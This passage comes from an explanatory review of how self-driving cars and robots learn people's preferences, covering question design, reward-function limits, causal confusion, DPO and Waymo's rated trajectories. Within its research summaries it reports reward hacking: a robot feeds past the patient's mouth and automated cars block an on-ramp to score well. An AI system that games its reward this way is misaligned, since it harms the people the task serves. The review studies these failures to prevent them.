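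The learner then applies the usual logistic formula to two kinds of comparison. The person presumably prefers the imaginary clip to the original. They also presumably prefer it to the clips that other comments would have produced, since they could have commented on anything and chose this comment.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon in a model kitchen, using 20 comments and 20 comparisons. Comments took 11% less time per answer, including typing, because people had only one clip to watch. The behaviour learned from comments also earned higher ratings overall (p < 0.05). Still, eight of the ten people found comparisons convenient, while six found comments convenient. Before a car could use this method, engineers would need driving clips paired with descriptions. The researchers leave vague remarks, such as "Be careful around that stove", to future work.

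Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, did test language in a driving simulator, together with steering corrections. Their system does not ask questions. The driver intervenes when they dislike what the car is doing, and can say why. A correction alone is ambiguous, because steering away from some traffic cones may also take the car further from a puddle. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, therefore judges which features the driver's words refer to and how their weights should change. Under the paper's assumptions, each weight changes by

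(ΔΦ + μ/s²) / (1/p² + 1/s²)

where ΔΦ is the correction's effect on the feature, μ is the change in weight that the language model suggests, and s² is the uncertainty of that suggestion. The last term, p², is large for features that the driver mentioned and small for the others.

As an invented example, suppose the correction increases the distance to both the cones and the puddle by 0.4. If the driver says nothing and p² is 1, both weights rise by 0.4. Then suppose the driver also says "Stay away from the cones!" If μ is 1 and s² is 0.25 for the cones, their weight rises by 0.88. If p² is 0.01 for the puddle and the language model suggests no change there, its weight rises by only 0.004. In simulations of driving and a robot arm, the method reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with corrections alone. Participants in two user studies preferred the resulting behaviour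 and found the system easier to understand.

Several other recent driving systems treat what people say as an instruction to carry out, not as evidence about an unknown reward function:

- *Drive As You Like* (2025) uses a language model to turn a remark such as "I'm going to be late soon" into one of four preset strategies. A remark can therefore convey at most two bits.
- *Drive My Way* (2026) turns instructions into settings for a reward function that combines safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts review the settings.
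- *RESPOND* (2025) shows the driver a summary of the risks around the car and takes a short reply, such as "Accelerate". It stores this as a rule, for example to accelerate when the risk ahead is below 0.6, and gives such rules priority only when the overall risk is low.

Systems that use passengers' remarks require little effort from them, but depend on engineers or a language model to interpret each remark correctly. For example, two passengers who both say they are late may want quite different driving.

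### Starting with a demonstration

A learner can also combine questions with a demonstration. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, uses a demonstration to start the belief and questions to refine it. The person first performs the task once, and the learner sets

starting belief in w ∝ exp(β_D × w · Φ(demonstration))

where β_D measures how closely people's demonstrations match what they want. Suppose the person in the lorry example follows the lorry. With β_D at 5, the starting belief in the hurried, balanced and cautious weights is 0.16, 0.30 and 0.54. With β_D at 1, the learner trusts the demonstration less, and the belief is 0.29, 0.33 and 0.37. Each answer then updates it as usual.

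On Driver, one demonstration followed by ten questions produced weights as accurate as those from 30 questions without a demonstration. Starting with a demonstration also reduced the number of questions needed on a lunar lander and a simulated robot arm. Using three demonstrations instead of one helped on Driver only during the first ten questions, and it slowed learning on the robot arm.

In these simulations, a planner that knew the true weights produced the demonstrations. The experiments therefore do not test the main objection to demonstrations, which is that people may not want to be driven the way they drive. If someone drives more aggressively than they would like their car to, the learner starts with the wrong belief and has to use some of its questions to correct it.

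Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as one of the options. Each question shows it with two new clips, the person ranks all three, and the favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. On Driver, this version did better after ten questions than the standard version did after 25.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should always come before questions. A demonstration provides the same information at any point, but the program can use it to choose better questions only if it comes first. In simulations with 100 random reward functions, this order was consistently but only slightly better than the reverse.

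The user study used a robot arm. Fifteen people trained it to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the arm did the task better with questions (p = 0.02), and they preferred the system with questions. After demonstrations alone, the arm often did not try to reach the target, in several cases because it had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. But people did not find the system with questions significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

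### Asking during the drive

For questions during the drive, Myers and colleagues reuse the logistic formula to compare the total future score the car can expect after each of two possible next actions, such as slowing down behind a car or moving right to overtake it. This resembles the regret model and also assumes that the passenger can judge how the drive will continue.

Before the highway experiments, the researchers trained the program on many combinations of driving preferences, so during a drive it only had to identify which combination fitted the passenger. Raising the threshold for asking reduced the number of questions but made the driving somewhat worse. The method did better than the two alternatives across a range of settings.

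In the online user study, 22 people each took five simulated drives with each method. Beforehand, they stated their preferred lane and speed, and the researchers told them to answer consistently.

| Measure | Asks when the answer is valuable | Asks when uncertain | Asks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked at important points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
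| Deviation from preferred speed | 8% | 15% | 11% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the same question in a row | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The method earned significantly higher ratings than random questions on every measure. Compared with asking when uncertain, only its rating for important points was significantly higher. Most of the questions asked when uncertain were repeats, so a simple rule against repeats might have closed some of the gap.

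At 30 metres per second, a speed within the study's range, a car travels 90 metres in the three seconds a passenger might take to answer. Myers and colleagues admit that slow answers are a problem where the car has to react fast, as in city traffic, and suggest predicting valuable questions several steps ahead.

### Information, effort and evidence

The table lists the maximum information that one answer could provide. Real answers provide much less, because people make mistakes and the learner can partly predict what they will say.

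| Form of question | Maximum bits per answer | Effort for the person | Evidence on driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two clips | 1 | Watch two clips and pick one | Many simulations and several small user studies |
| Choice with "about equal" | 1.6 | The same, but easier when the clips are alike | Simulated people |
| Ranking of three clips | 2.6 | Watch three clips and put them in order | Simulated people |
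| Slider with 21 positions | 4.4 | Watch two clips and judge the size of the difference | Simulated people; real people only with a drinks robot |
| Choice plus one of seven features | 3.8 | Two answers for each pair of clips | Ten people chose the resulting driving 74% of the time |
| Choice plus reason tags | 1, plus up to 1 per tag | Pick a clip and tick reasons | None on roads; a simulated off-road robot |
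| Free comment on one clip | No fixed limit | Watch one clip and put a wish into words | None; robot arms only |
| Steering correction with a comment | No fixed limit | Notice a problem, steer and speak | Driving simulator, including a user study |
| One demonstration, then choices | No fixed limit for the demonstration; 1 per choice | Drive once, then answer questions | Simulated people with near-ideal demonstrations |
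| Choice of next action during the drive | 1 | Answer at once, in traffic | 22 people in an online highway simulation |

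## What the learned reward can and cannot express

Better questions and richer answers help a learner find the right weights, but sometimes no set of weights is right. Suppose a driver is hurried on dry roads and cautious in rain, and the learner's only features are progress and clearance. This driver would answer "overtake" to the lorry question with probability 0.80 on a dry road and 0.13 in rain. If half the clips show rain, the driver says "overtake" about 47% of the time. Because the learner has no record of the weather, the driver seems undecided, and the balanced weights fit the answers best. After 20 answers, the learner will typically consider the balanced weights more than 200 times as probable as the hurried ones.

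The car will then follow the lorry in all weather, so this driver loses 37% of the possible score whenever the road is dry. If every clip had shown a dry road, the algorithm would have learned the hurried weights, and the car would overtake in the rain.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Measuring the rain does not solve the problem by itself. Both clips in a question show the same weather, so a feature for rain adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Engineers have to add an *interaction*, a feature that multiplies two others:

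R = w₁ × progress + w₂ × clearance + w₃ × rain × clearance

Here rain is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. With weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, overtaking scores 0.76 and following 0.48 on a dry road, while in the rain following scores 0.96 and overtaking 0.88. But somebody has to think of adding this interaction. Seven features give 21 possible pairs, and each pair adds another weight to learn.

A weighted sum also can't represent a threshold. If the feature is the gap, widening it from 5 to 10 metres adds as much to the score as widening it from 95 to 100, although most people would presumably care only about the first. Engineers usually get round this by applying a nonlinear function to the feature before the weights are learned. The Driver test problem, for example, penalises the squared difference from a reference speed. This lets the car settle at a moderate speed but assumes everyone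 has the same ideal speed.

Thresholds were still causing difficulty in October 2026, when Mo, Wang and colleagues published *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*. They tested a system that learns weights for speed, gentle acceleration and motion sickness. One of their three simulated passengers enjoys speed until motion sickness reaches 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, when the passenger's mood score drops from its usual range of 0 to 1 to −1,000. The researchers had designed the motion-sickness feature to rise steeply between 0.75 and 1, so the system had the threshold's approximate location built in before learning began. The same curve is used for every passenger, and it would be a much worse fit for someone who feels fine up to 3.

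Mo and colleagues tested each passenger at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. Learning improved the average mood in seven of the nine cases, but they report that the method has limits when preferences are sensitive to thresholds.

### Learning a feature from the answers

Instead of guessing which features are missing, engineers can train a neural network to supply one. Katz and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), kept the four hand-written features of the Driver problem and added a fifth:

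R = weighted sum of the four features + w₅ × (output of the network)

The network receives the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. It has about 600 adjustable numbers, so it can represent curves, thresholds and interactions among these measurements.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, which the program chose using only the four original features. The program then trained the network and adjusted the weights on the first 70 answers, and used the other 30 to pick the best of 40 training runs. The drivers answered 75 new questions as a test. The extra feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The gains were small for drivers whose answers the original features already predicted well.

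The best trajectories also differed more between drivers with the learned feature. With four features, they were almost identical except for one driver's, which started in reverse because that driver had often chosen clips of the car going backwards. The trajectories produced with the learned feature all stayed on the road and avoided collisions, except the one for the driver whose predictions had not improved. Nobody rated the trajectories, so it is unclear whether the drivers would have preferred these to the earlier ones.

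The network can combine only the measurements it receives. At first, it received the distance to the other car but not the direction, so it could not distinguish driving ahead of that car from driving behind it. When the researchers added a measurement of whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature for one driver showed a preference for being in front. Similarly, a network with no measurement of rain could not learn that the driver who is cautious only in wet weather drives differently when it rains.

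### Curved reward functions

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, keep hand-written features but drop the weights. They let the score be any fairly smooth function of the features, and represent the learner's belief about that function with a *Gaussian process*. This is a belief in which trajectories with similar features probably have similar scores. In the standard version, the correlation between the scores of two trajectories is

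exp(−θ × d²)

where d is the distance between their features and θ controls how quickly the similarity fades. With θ at 10, the correlation is 0.90 for trajectories 0.1 apart and only 0.08 for trajectories 0.5 apart.

An answer changes the learner's estimates mostly for trajectories that resemble the two clips being compared. Its estimates for other trajectories remain uncertain. The learner can quantify its uncertainty for any trajectory, and it uses this uncertainty to choose the question with the highest information gain. If rain were one of the features, answers about wet roads would hardly affect the scores for dry ones. The learner could then learn that clearance matters more in rain without an engineer specifying the interaction.

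The driving tests used only simulated people, with five random reward functions that were weighted sums and five that were nonlinear. When the true reward function was nonlinear, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than the weighted-sum model, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true function was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

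In a different task, ten real people taught a robot arm to hit a golf ball towards their favourite of eight targets. The features were the speed and angle of the shot. A weighted sum of these is always highest at an edge of the robot's range, so it can't be highest at a target in the middle. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of people's answers, compared with 62% for the weighted sum. People rated its best shot at 6.9 out of 9, compared with 3.4 for the weighted sum's. Even a Gaussian process that learned from random questions had an average rating of 5.1. In this task, the form of the reward function seems to have mattered more than the choice of questions.

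Driving has the same problem whenever people prefer something moderate, such as a two-second gap. But golf needed only two features, and Bıyık and colleagues warn that their method takes much more computing with many features. With more features, there are also more combinations that no answer has covered.

### Preferences that change during the drive

A curved reward function still gives the same trajectory the same score every time, so it can't describe the passenger who loses patience after letting another car merge. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, treat such a passenger as having two moods, each with its own weights. What happens in one clip affects the mood in the next:

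P(impatient next) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · Φ(ξ)))

Here Φ(ξ) stands for the features of the clip the person just watched, and α is another set of weights the program has to learn.

Separate questions can't show how one experience affects the next choice, so the method chains them. The person first watches a clip that sets the scene, such as one of another car cutting in, and then chooses between two continuations. The second question starts where the chosen clip ended. The person's mood is hidden, so the program adds up the probability of both answers over every possible sequence of moods.

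Suppose a person has the cautious weights when calm and the hurried weights when impatient. If the previous clip makes impatience 10% likely, the probability of "follow" is 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.80. If the person has just been stuck behind a slow car and impatience is 80% likely, the probability of "follow" falls to 0.33.

In simulations, the program could recover both sets of weights and α, but it needed hundreds of chained questions, and more when the simulated people made errors. The user study was less successful. The researchers first learned a general belief from 50 chained questions and used it as the starting point for each of ten people. The two reward functions they learned for each person were very similar, and their scores for a typical trajectory differed by only 6 to 12%. People rated the driving from both functions highly, but their preference between the two did not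 depend significantly on their supposed mood.

Basu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Acceptable driving is a tiny part of all possible driving, so the program may have used most of its questions to find it. The simulator may also have been too unrealistic to make anyone angry. The shared starting point could also have pulled everyone towards the same weights. The result is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences stay the same in traffic, and equally weak support for learning two reward functions.

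Later driving systems have mostly avoided the problem of changing preferences. Mo and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed while the system learns them, and note that handling changes would require a different model or giving less weight to old answers. *Drive My Way* combines a long-term preference with the passenger's current instruction, so a passenger who becomes impatient has to tell the system.

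### Right answers for the wrong reason

A flexible model can also fit people's answers by relying on a feature that merely correlates with what they want, a problem called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simulated robot tasks where the true reward function was known. The three main tasks were reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm.

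For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and mixed in random actions at six levels, from none to all. This gave 324 trajectories of varying quality, which form 52,326 pairs. A program labelled each pair according to the true reward, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. They then trained a new policy on the network's scores.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
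|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed because they did what the reward models scored highly. In the feeding task, nearly every clip showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, and this difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reward model gave this policy an average score of 277 but gave only 124 to the policy that fed the patient properly.

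High accuracy on new pairs hid the reward model's flaws because those pairs resembled the training pairs. Optimizing the reward then led the policy into situations that appeared in neither set. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast, because speed and success were slightly correlated in the training clips. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the policy. Errors in the answers made the policies much worse, although accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

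None of these tasks involved driving, but the Driver problem could cause similar confusion. The other car always starts in the right-hand lane, so "keep away from the other car" and "keep left" will often favour the same trajectory. In the study by Katz and colleagues, one person's learned feature was highest just to the left of the other car. They interpret this as a wish to keep up with traffic, but it may also reflect where the road was free.

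### Which errors more questions can fix

More questions help when the reward function has the right form and the learner is unsure only of the weights. Demonstrations often leave this uncertainty. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that a demonstration can't show whether the person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. Someone who passes close to a cyclist may not mind small gaps, or may have been watching the traffic lights.

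*Asking Smarter Questions* deals with this by discarding what the demonstrations suggested about such features and telling people which one to consider as they answer. In a study where twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry coffee, each measure significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and using both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. But in simulations with one neglected feature, the instruction helped less as more questions were asked, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

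If two features always occur together in the clips, more clips of the same kind may not help. In the study by Tien and colleagues, increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. The learner needs clips in which the features occur separately, such as clips with the other car on the left. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates the same problem with a video game whose coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

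A person's reasons for their answers can also separate features that occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on simulated robots that had to pick the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. Each answer came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turned the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents trajectories. The researchers then trained the network to predict the choice from the clips' difference along that direction, and to keep the clips equal in all other directions.

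With 1,000 comparisons per task, a standard reward model was correct 54% of the time after the colour swap in the picking task. Training on a second task, where the larger cube had the other colour, raised this to 60%, and adding the reasons in this way raised it to 82%. Training the network to predict the reasons as well, much as in the off-road study with reason tags, reached only 62%. Doubling the number of comparisons barely helped the standard methods but raised the new method's accuracy to 91%. A program wrote the reasons, and they were always correct, but a passenger might give incorrect ones.

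Researchers working on language models have tried other remedies. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds artificial training pairs, some that differ in quality and others only in irrelevant ways. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that should affect the score from those that should not, such as answer length. For driving, engineers could train the reward model to give the same score to two clips that show the same manoeuvre in different scenery.

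Some errors appear only once a policy has exploited the reward, so the questions have to include that policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives a motorway example in which engineers reward a fleet of automated cars for high average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the traffic. The paper's method compares this policy's trajectories with those of a policy that imitates human driving, and learns a correction to the original reward. Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the worse trajectory's score instead of raising the better one's. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

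The repaired reward led to better traffic flow than the imitation policy did. The method had a clear advantage over learning a reward from scratch in three other tasks but not in this one. A program answered all the questions. Including the policy's own behaviour in the comparisons isn't always enough. Tien and colleagues added new trajectories from the latest policy over 50 rounds, and the policies still performed badly. Penalising policies for straying from the situations in the training clips made the results worse.

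Asking more questions won't help if people are responding to something the learner can't observe. In another test of the feeding task, the success rate was 97% when the reward model received all the relevant measurements, and 4% when it received none about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot could do the task without that information, but the reward model needed it to learn what people wanted.

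When the learned reward lacks a feature that matters to the driver, the driver's answers can look careless. In the rain example, the learner would predict only about 53% of the answers, however many it collected, while one with weather as a feature would predict 84%. Repeating a question could help distinguish a missing feature from carelessness. A careless person will often contradict themselves about the same clips, whereas this driver will mostly give the same answer as long as the weather in the clips is the same.

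When engineers suspect that a feature is missing, they can ask people to teach it directly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a robot that learns a new feature from human input about that feature alone, and then learns how much it matters. This may work better than relying on a network to find the feature in people's answers. In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues gave the network all the measurements it needed to recognise a proper scratch, but it did not learn to combine them. The policy improved greatly only when they added "scratched" as a ready-made feature. For the driver who is cautious in rain, engineers would first have to give the learner a measurement of the weather, such as a signal from the windscreen wipers.

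## Training driving policies on human preferences

A learned reward function scores manoeuvres but cannot control a car by itself. Engineers have three main ways to turn people's answers into driving behaviour. They can have a planner search for the highest-scoring trajectory during the drive, train a policy in advance to score well on a reward model, or train the policy directly on the answers.

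### Planning on the learned reward

Most of the experiments on choosing questions used a planner. After the last answer, the planner generates many trajectories, scores each with the learned weights and drives the one with the highest score. In the lorry example, after one answer of "follow", following scores 0.65 under the average weights. The third option from the ranking example, letting the approaching car pass and then overtaking, scores 0.66. If the planner considers this option too, the car waits and then overtakes, although nobody asked the person about waiting. New answers take effect immediately because they change only the weights, and the planner needs no training.

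The drawback is that the planner does all this work while the car is driving. It has a fraction of a second to predict what other vehicles will do and compare its options, and it can't choose a manoeuvre it did not generate. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner called EMPlan that reduces this work. EMPlan starts from 256 typical trajectories extracted from recorded driving. A neural network adjusts each one to the scene and predicts how it would score, and the car drives the one with the highest total. This takes 21 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, compared with 105 for an older planner that compares 8,192 trajectories. EMPlan's scores come from rules instead of people's answers, but the same search would work with either.

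### Training a reward model and then a policy

Engineers can also do the optimisation beforehand. They fit a neural reward model to people's comparisons, using the same loss as before, and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy tries out trajectories, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. One group has trained a simulated car to change lanes this way.

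The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for trajectory y in scene x. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally a copy made before this stage began, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only for driving that resembles what people compared. It does not always help, and a similar penalty made the results worse in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments.

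Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in how they decide whether a score is good. One standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict the score and favours behaviour that beats the prediction. Most recent driving systems use versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead, according to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from July 2026. GRPO samples several trajectories for the same scene and gives each an advantage:

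advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the policy proposes trajectories for overtaking, waiting and following, and the reward model scores them 0.34, 0.68 and 0.72, as a cautious person would, the advantages are −1.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Training then makes overtaking less likely and the other two more likely. If all the trajectories score the same, the policy learns nothing, which Yang and colleagues describe as a common problem in routine scenes.

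A reward model can learn from evidence other than comparisons. Yang and colleagues list systems that learn from physiological reactions, including brain signals, and one whose reward model learned to reproduce a benchmark's rule-based scores.

### Direct preference optimization

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed, for language models, how to get the effect of both stages from a single one. Their method, DPO, starts from a mathematical fact about the objective above. The policy that maximises it is

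π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to trajectory y in scene x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy therefore takes the reference policy's probabilities and scales them up for high-reward trajectories and down for low-reward ones. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ ln Z(x)

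This means that any policy implies a reward function. Apart from a constant for the scene, a trajectory's reward is λ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference did. Both trajectories in a preference pair belong to the same scene, so the constant cancels out of the choice model. Putting the implied reward into the logistic formula gives a loss that contains no reward model:

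loss = −ln σ( λ { ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] } )

- x is the scene, y_w the trajectory the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected.
- The first logarithm is positive if training has made the preferred trajectory more probable, and the second does the same sum for the rejected one.
- λ converts the difference into a gap in reward. Papers usually call it β, but it is not the β that measures how consistently people answer.
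- σ is the logistic curve from the choice model, which turns the gap into the probability that the person would give this answer.
- −ln makes the loss small when that probability is high.

Before training, the policy and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the same as for guessing. Suppose the reference policy overtakes the lorry with probability of about 0.7 and follows it with probability 0.3, and a cautious person would answer "follow" 87% of the time. With λ at 1, the policy that best fits many such answers follows 74% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the value in one of the driving systems below, it follows more than 99.9% of the time. If every answer is "follow", the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the policy's probability of following approaches 1.

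The loss also depends only on how the two trajectories' probabilities change relative to each other. With λ at 1, a policy that follows and overtakes with equal probability has a loss of 0.36. A policy that follows with probability 0.2, overtakes with probability 0.1 and otherwise does something nobody compared has a lower loss, 0.19, even though it is less likely to do what the person wanted. Engineers therefore often combine DPO with continued training on good examples.

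DPO is simpler than training two models, and it avoids reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. But it requires computing the probability the policy assigns to any given trajectory. This is easy if the policy chooses from a fixed list of trajectories, and harder if it generates them by gradually removing noise, as diffusion models do. The policy also has to be retrained if the passenger's preferences change, whereas a planner would only need new reward weights.

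### Imitate first, then refine

In the early experiments, only the learned reward guided the car's driving. Large end-to-end models, single networks that turn camera images into a trajectory, usually learn to drive from recordings first. Preference training then refines the resulting policy, which also serves as the reference policy in DPO.

Yang and colleagues give several reasons why imitation alone is not enough. Small errors accumulate until the car is in a situation the recordings don't cover, and recordings seldom show how to recover. The training loss also measures distance from the recorded path, and two paths at the same distance can differ greatly in quality. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. A plan that stops two metres later than the human driver may hit the car in front, while one that stops two metres earlier is probably safe,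 but the loss is the same for both.

Preference training addresses this because each pair shows which of two deviations is worse. Recent systems use similar mathematics but get their preferences from very different sources.

### Waymo's rated trajectories

The most careful human labels are probably those from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, selected 4,021 twenty-second recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over. They published ratings for the 479 recordings in the validation set. Trained raters worked as follows:

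1. They watched the recording and marked the earliest moment at which the critical event was visible.
2. A prediction model generated up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment, and software narrowed them down to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
3. The raters picked three, including at least one good one, and scored each from 0 to 10.

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and they may deduct more if several faults occur together. These deductions amount to a reward function whose weights Waymo chose. A trajectory whose only fault is a near miss would score 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Xu, Lin and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, so the scale seems to let some unsafe trajectories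 pass unless raters deduct more than the standard 2 points.

The *rater feedback score* extends these ratings to trajectories that nobody has rated. It compares a car's plan with each of the three rated trajectories after three and five seconds:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise distances between the plan and the rated trajectory, after each is divided by its tolerance. At speeds above 11 metres per second, the tolerance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. A plan 4 metres ahead of a trajectory rated 10 still earns 10, but one 5 metres ahead earns 5.6. The final score uses the best match among the three trajectories, averages the two times and is never below 4.

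Across 19 systems submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, the rater feedback score correlated only mildly with distance from the recorded path. Two of the systems used reinforcement learning, with Poutine rewarded for the rater feedback score and AutoVLA for closeness to the recorded path. Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning and finished with a score of 7.99, against 7.56 for AutoVLA. Xu, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference in gains mainly to the reward. That is plausible, but the two systems also differed in their training data and in how they reasoned about the scene, and Poutine was trained on the same score used to rank it.

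These labels come from raters who applied a company's criteria on a screen, not from passengers. The other road users followed their recorded paths regardless of the trajectory being rated.

### Drivers' takeovers

A driver who takes over from an automated system shows, without being asked, that they disliked what it was doing. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), also titled *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used takeovers to find scenes that reveal a driving style. The team, which included staff of the carmaker Li Auto, collected 4,489 clips of "aggressive" human driving, such as overtaking a cyclist instead of staying behind.

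Their system, TrajHF, rewards trajectories for staying close to the human driver's path in these clips, both on average and at the end of the trajectory. Despite the paper's title, it does not fit a reward model to comparisons, so the human feedback consists of choosing whom to imitate. For each scene, the policy generates eight trajectories, and GRPO favours those nearest to the driver's path. A second loss keeps the policy close to its original driving.

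Five professional annotators then compared trajectories without knowing which model had produced them. They judged the refined policy at least as good as the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a policy refined by ordinary imitation of the same clips. The researchers had picked 199 clips where the original policy deviated from the desired style, which left plenty of room for improvement. The annotators judged whether the driving was suitably aggressive rather than whether they would want to ride in the car.

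The choice of reward is odd, since Li and colleagues themselves argue that distance from a recorded path is a poor measure of style. A plan can overtake a cyclist while several metres from that path, or stay behind the cyclist while close to it. The refined policy also produced less varied trajectories than the original.

Yang and colleagues' TakeAD builds preference pairs for DPO from takeovers, the moments when an expert (which can be a program in simulation) took control or the system disengaged. On Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark in which other traffic reacts to the car, it completed 41% of routes successfully. Shang and colleagues' DriveDPO completed 31%, but the two started from different base models, so the gap is weak evidence about how useful takeovers are as a source of preference pairs.

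Takeovers take almost no effort to collect and concern situations that matter to the driver. But they only capture behaviour bad enough to act on, and a driver who did not intervene may have been content, inattentive or patient. The driver's manoeuvre also isn't necessarily what they wanted the car to do. Schwager and colleagues, for example, found late and exaggerated pedal corrections.

### A vision-language model as the judge

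Instead of paying raters, engineers can show the options to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. In *VL-DPO* (2026), Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each scene, a pretrained driving model generated 12 trajectories. Gemini received camera images from the past few seconds, an overhead drawing of each trajectory, the car's speed and its route. The researchers prompted it to consider the important objects, their likely movements and the risks before picking one trajectory. Pairing this choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 preference pairs for DPO.

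The researchers compared this with learning from Waymo's human ratings. In the table, imitation means training on the trajectory that raters scored highest. Displacement error is the average distance from that trajectory over five seconds.

| Training after the pretrained model | Rater feedback score | Displacement error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.20 |
| DPO on Gemini's pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 |
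| Imitation | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and DPO on human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Combining imitation with Gemini's pairs gave the best rater score, but most of the improvement came from the imitation, which used human labels. Training on Gemini's pairs alone raised the rater score only slightly and moved the driving further from what people preferred. This may have happened because DPO can lower the probability of both trajectories in a pair.

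Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that Gemini's pairs led to a higher rater score than human pairs because they are more varied and informative. The comparison doesn't show that Gemini judges trajectories better than the raters, because Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene and the raters only three. Gemini's chosen trajectories averaged 7.30 when scored directly, barely above the 7.23 for the trajectories to which the driving model assigned the highest probability. Using three pairs from each source would help separate the effect of label quality from the effect of quantity.

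A practical advantage is that Gemini is needed only to prepare the training data. The finished policy is no slower than before.

### Preferences from rules

The cheapest source is a formula. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, scores a four-second trajectory with the PDM score:

PDM score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1, and papers report the result out of 100. "No collision" counts only collisions that are the car's fault. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths and do not react.

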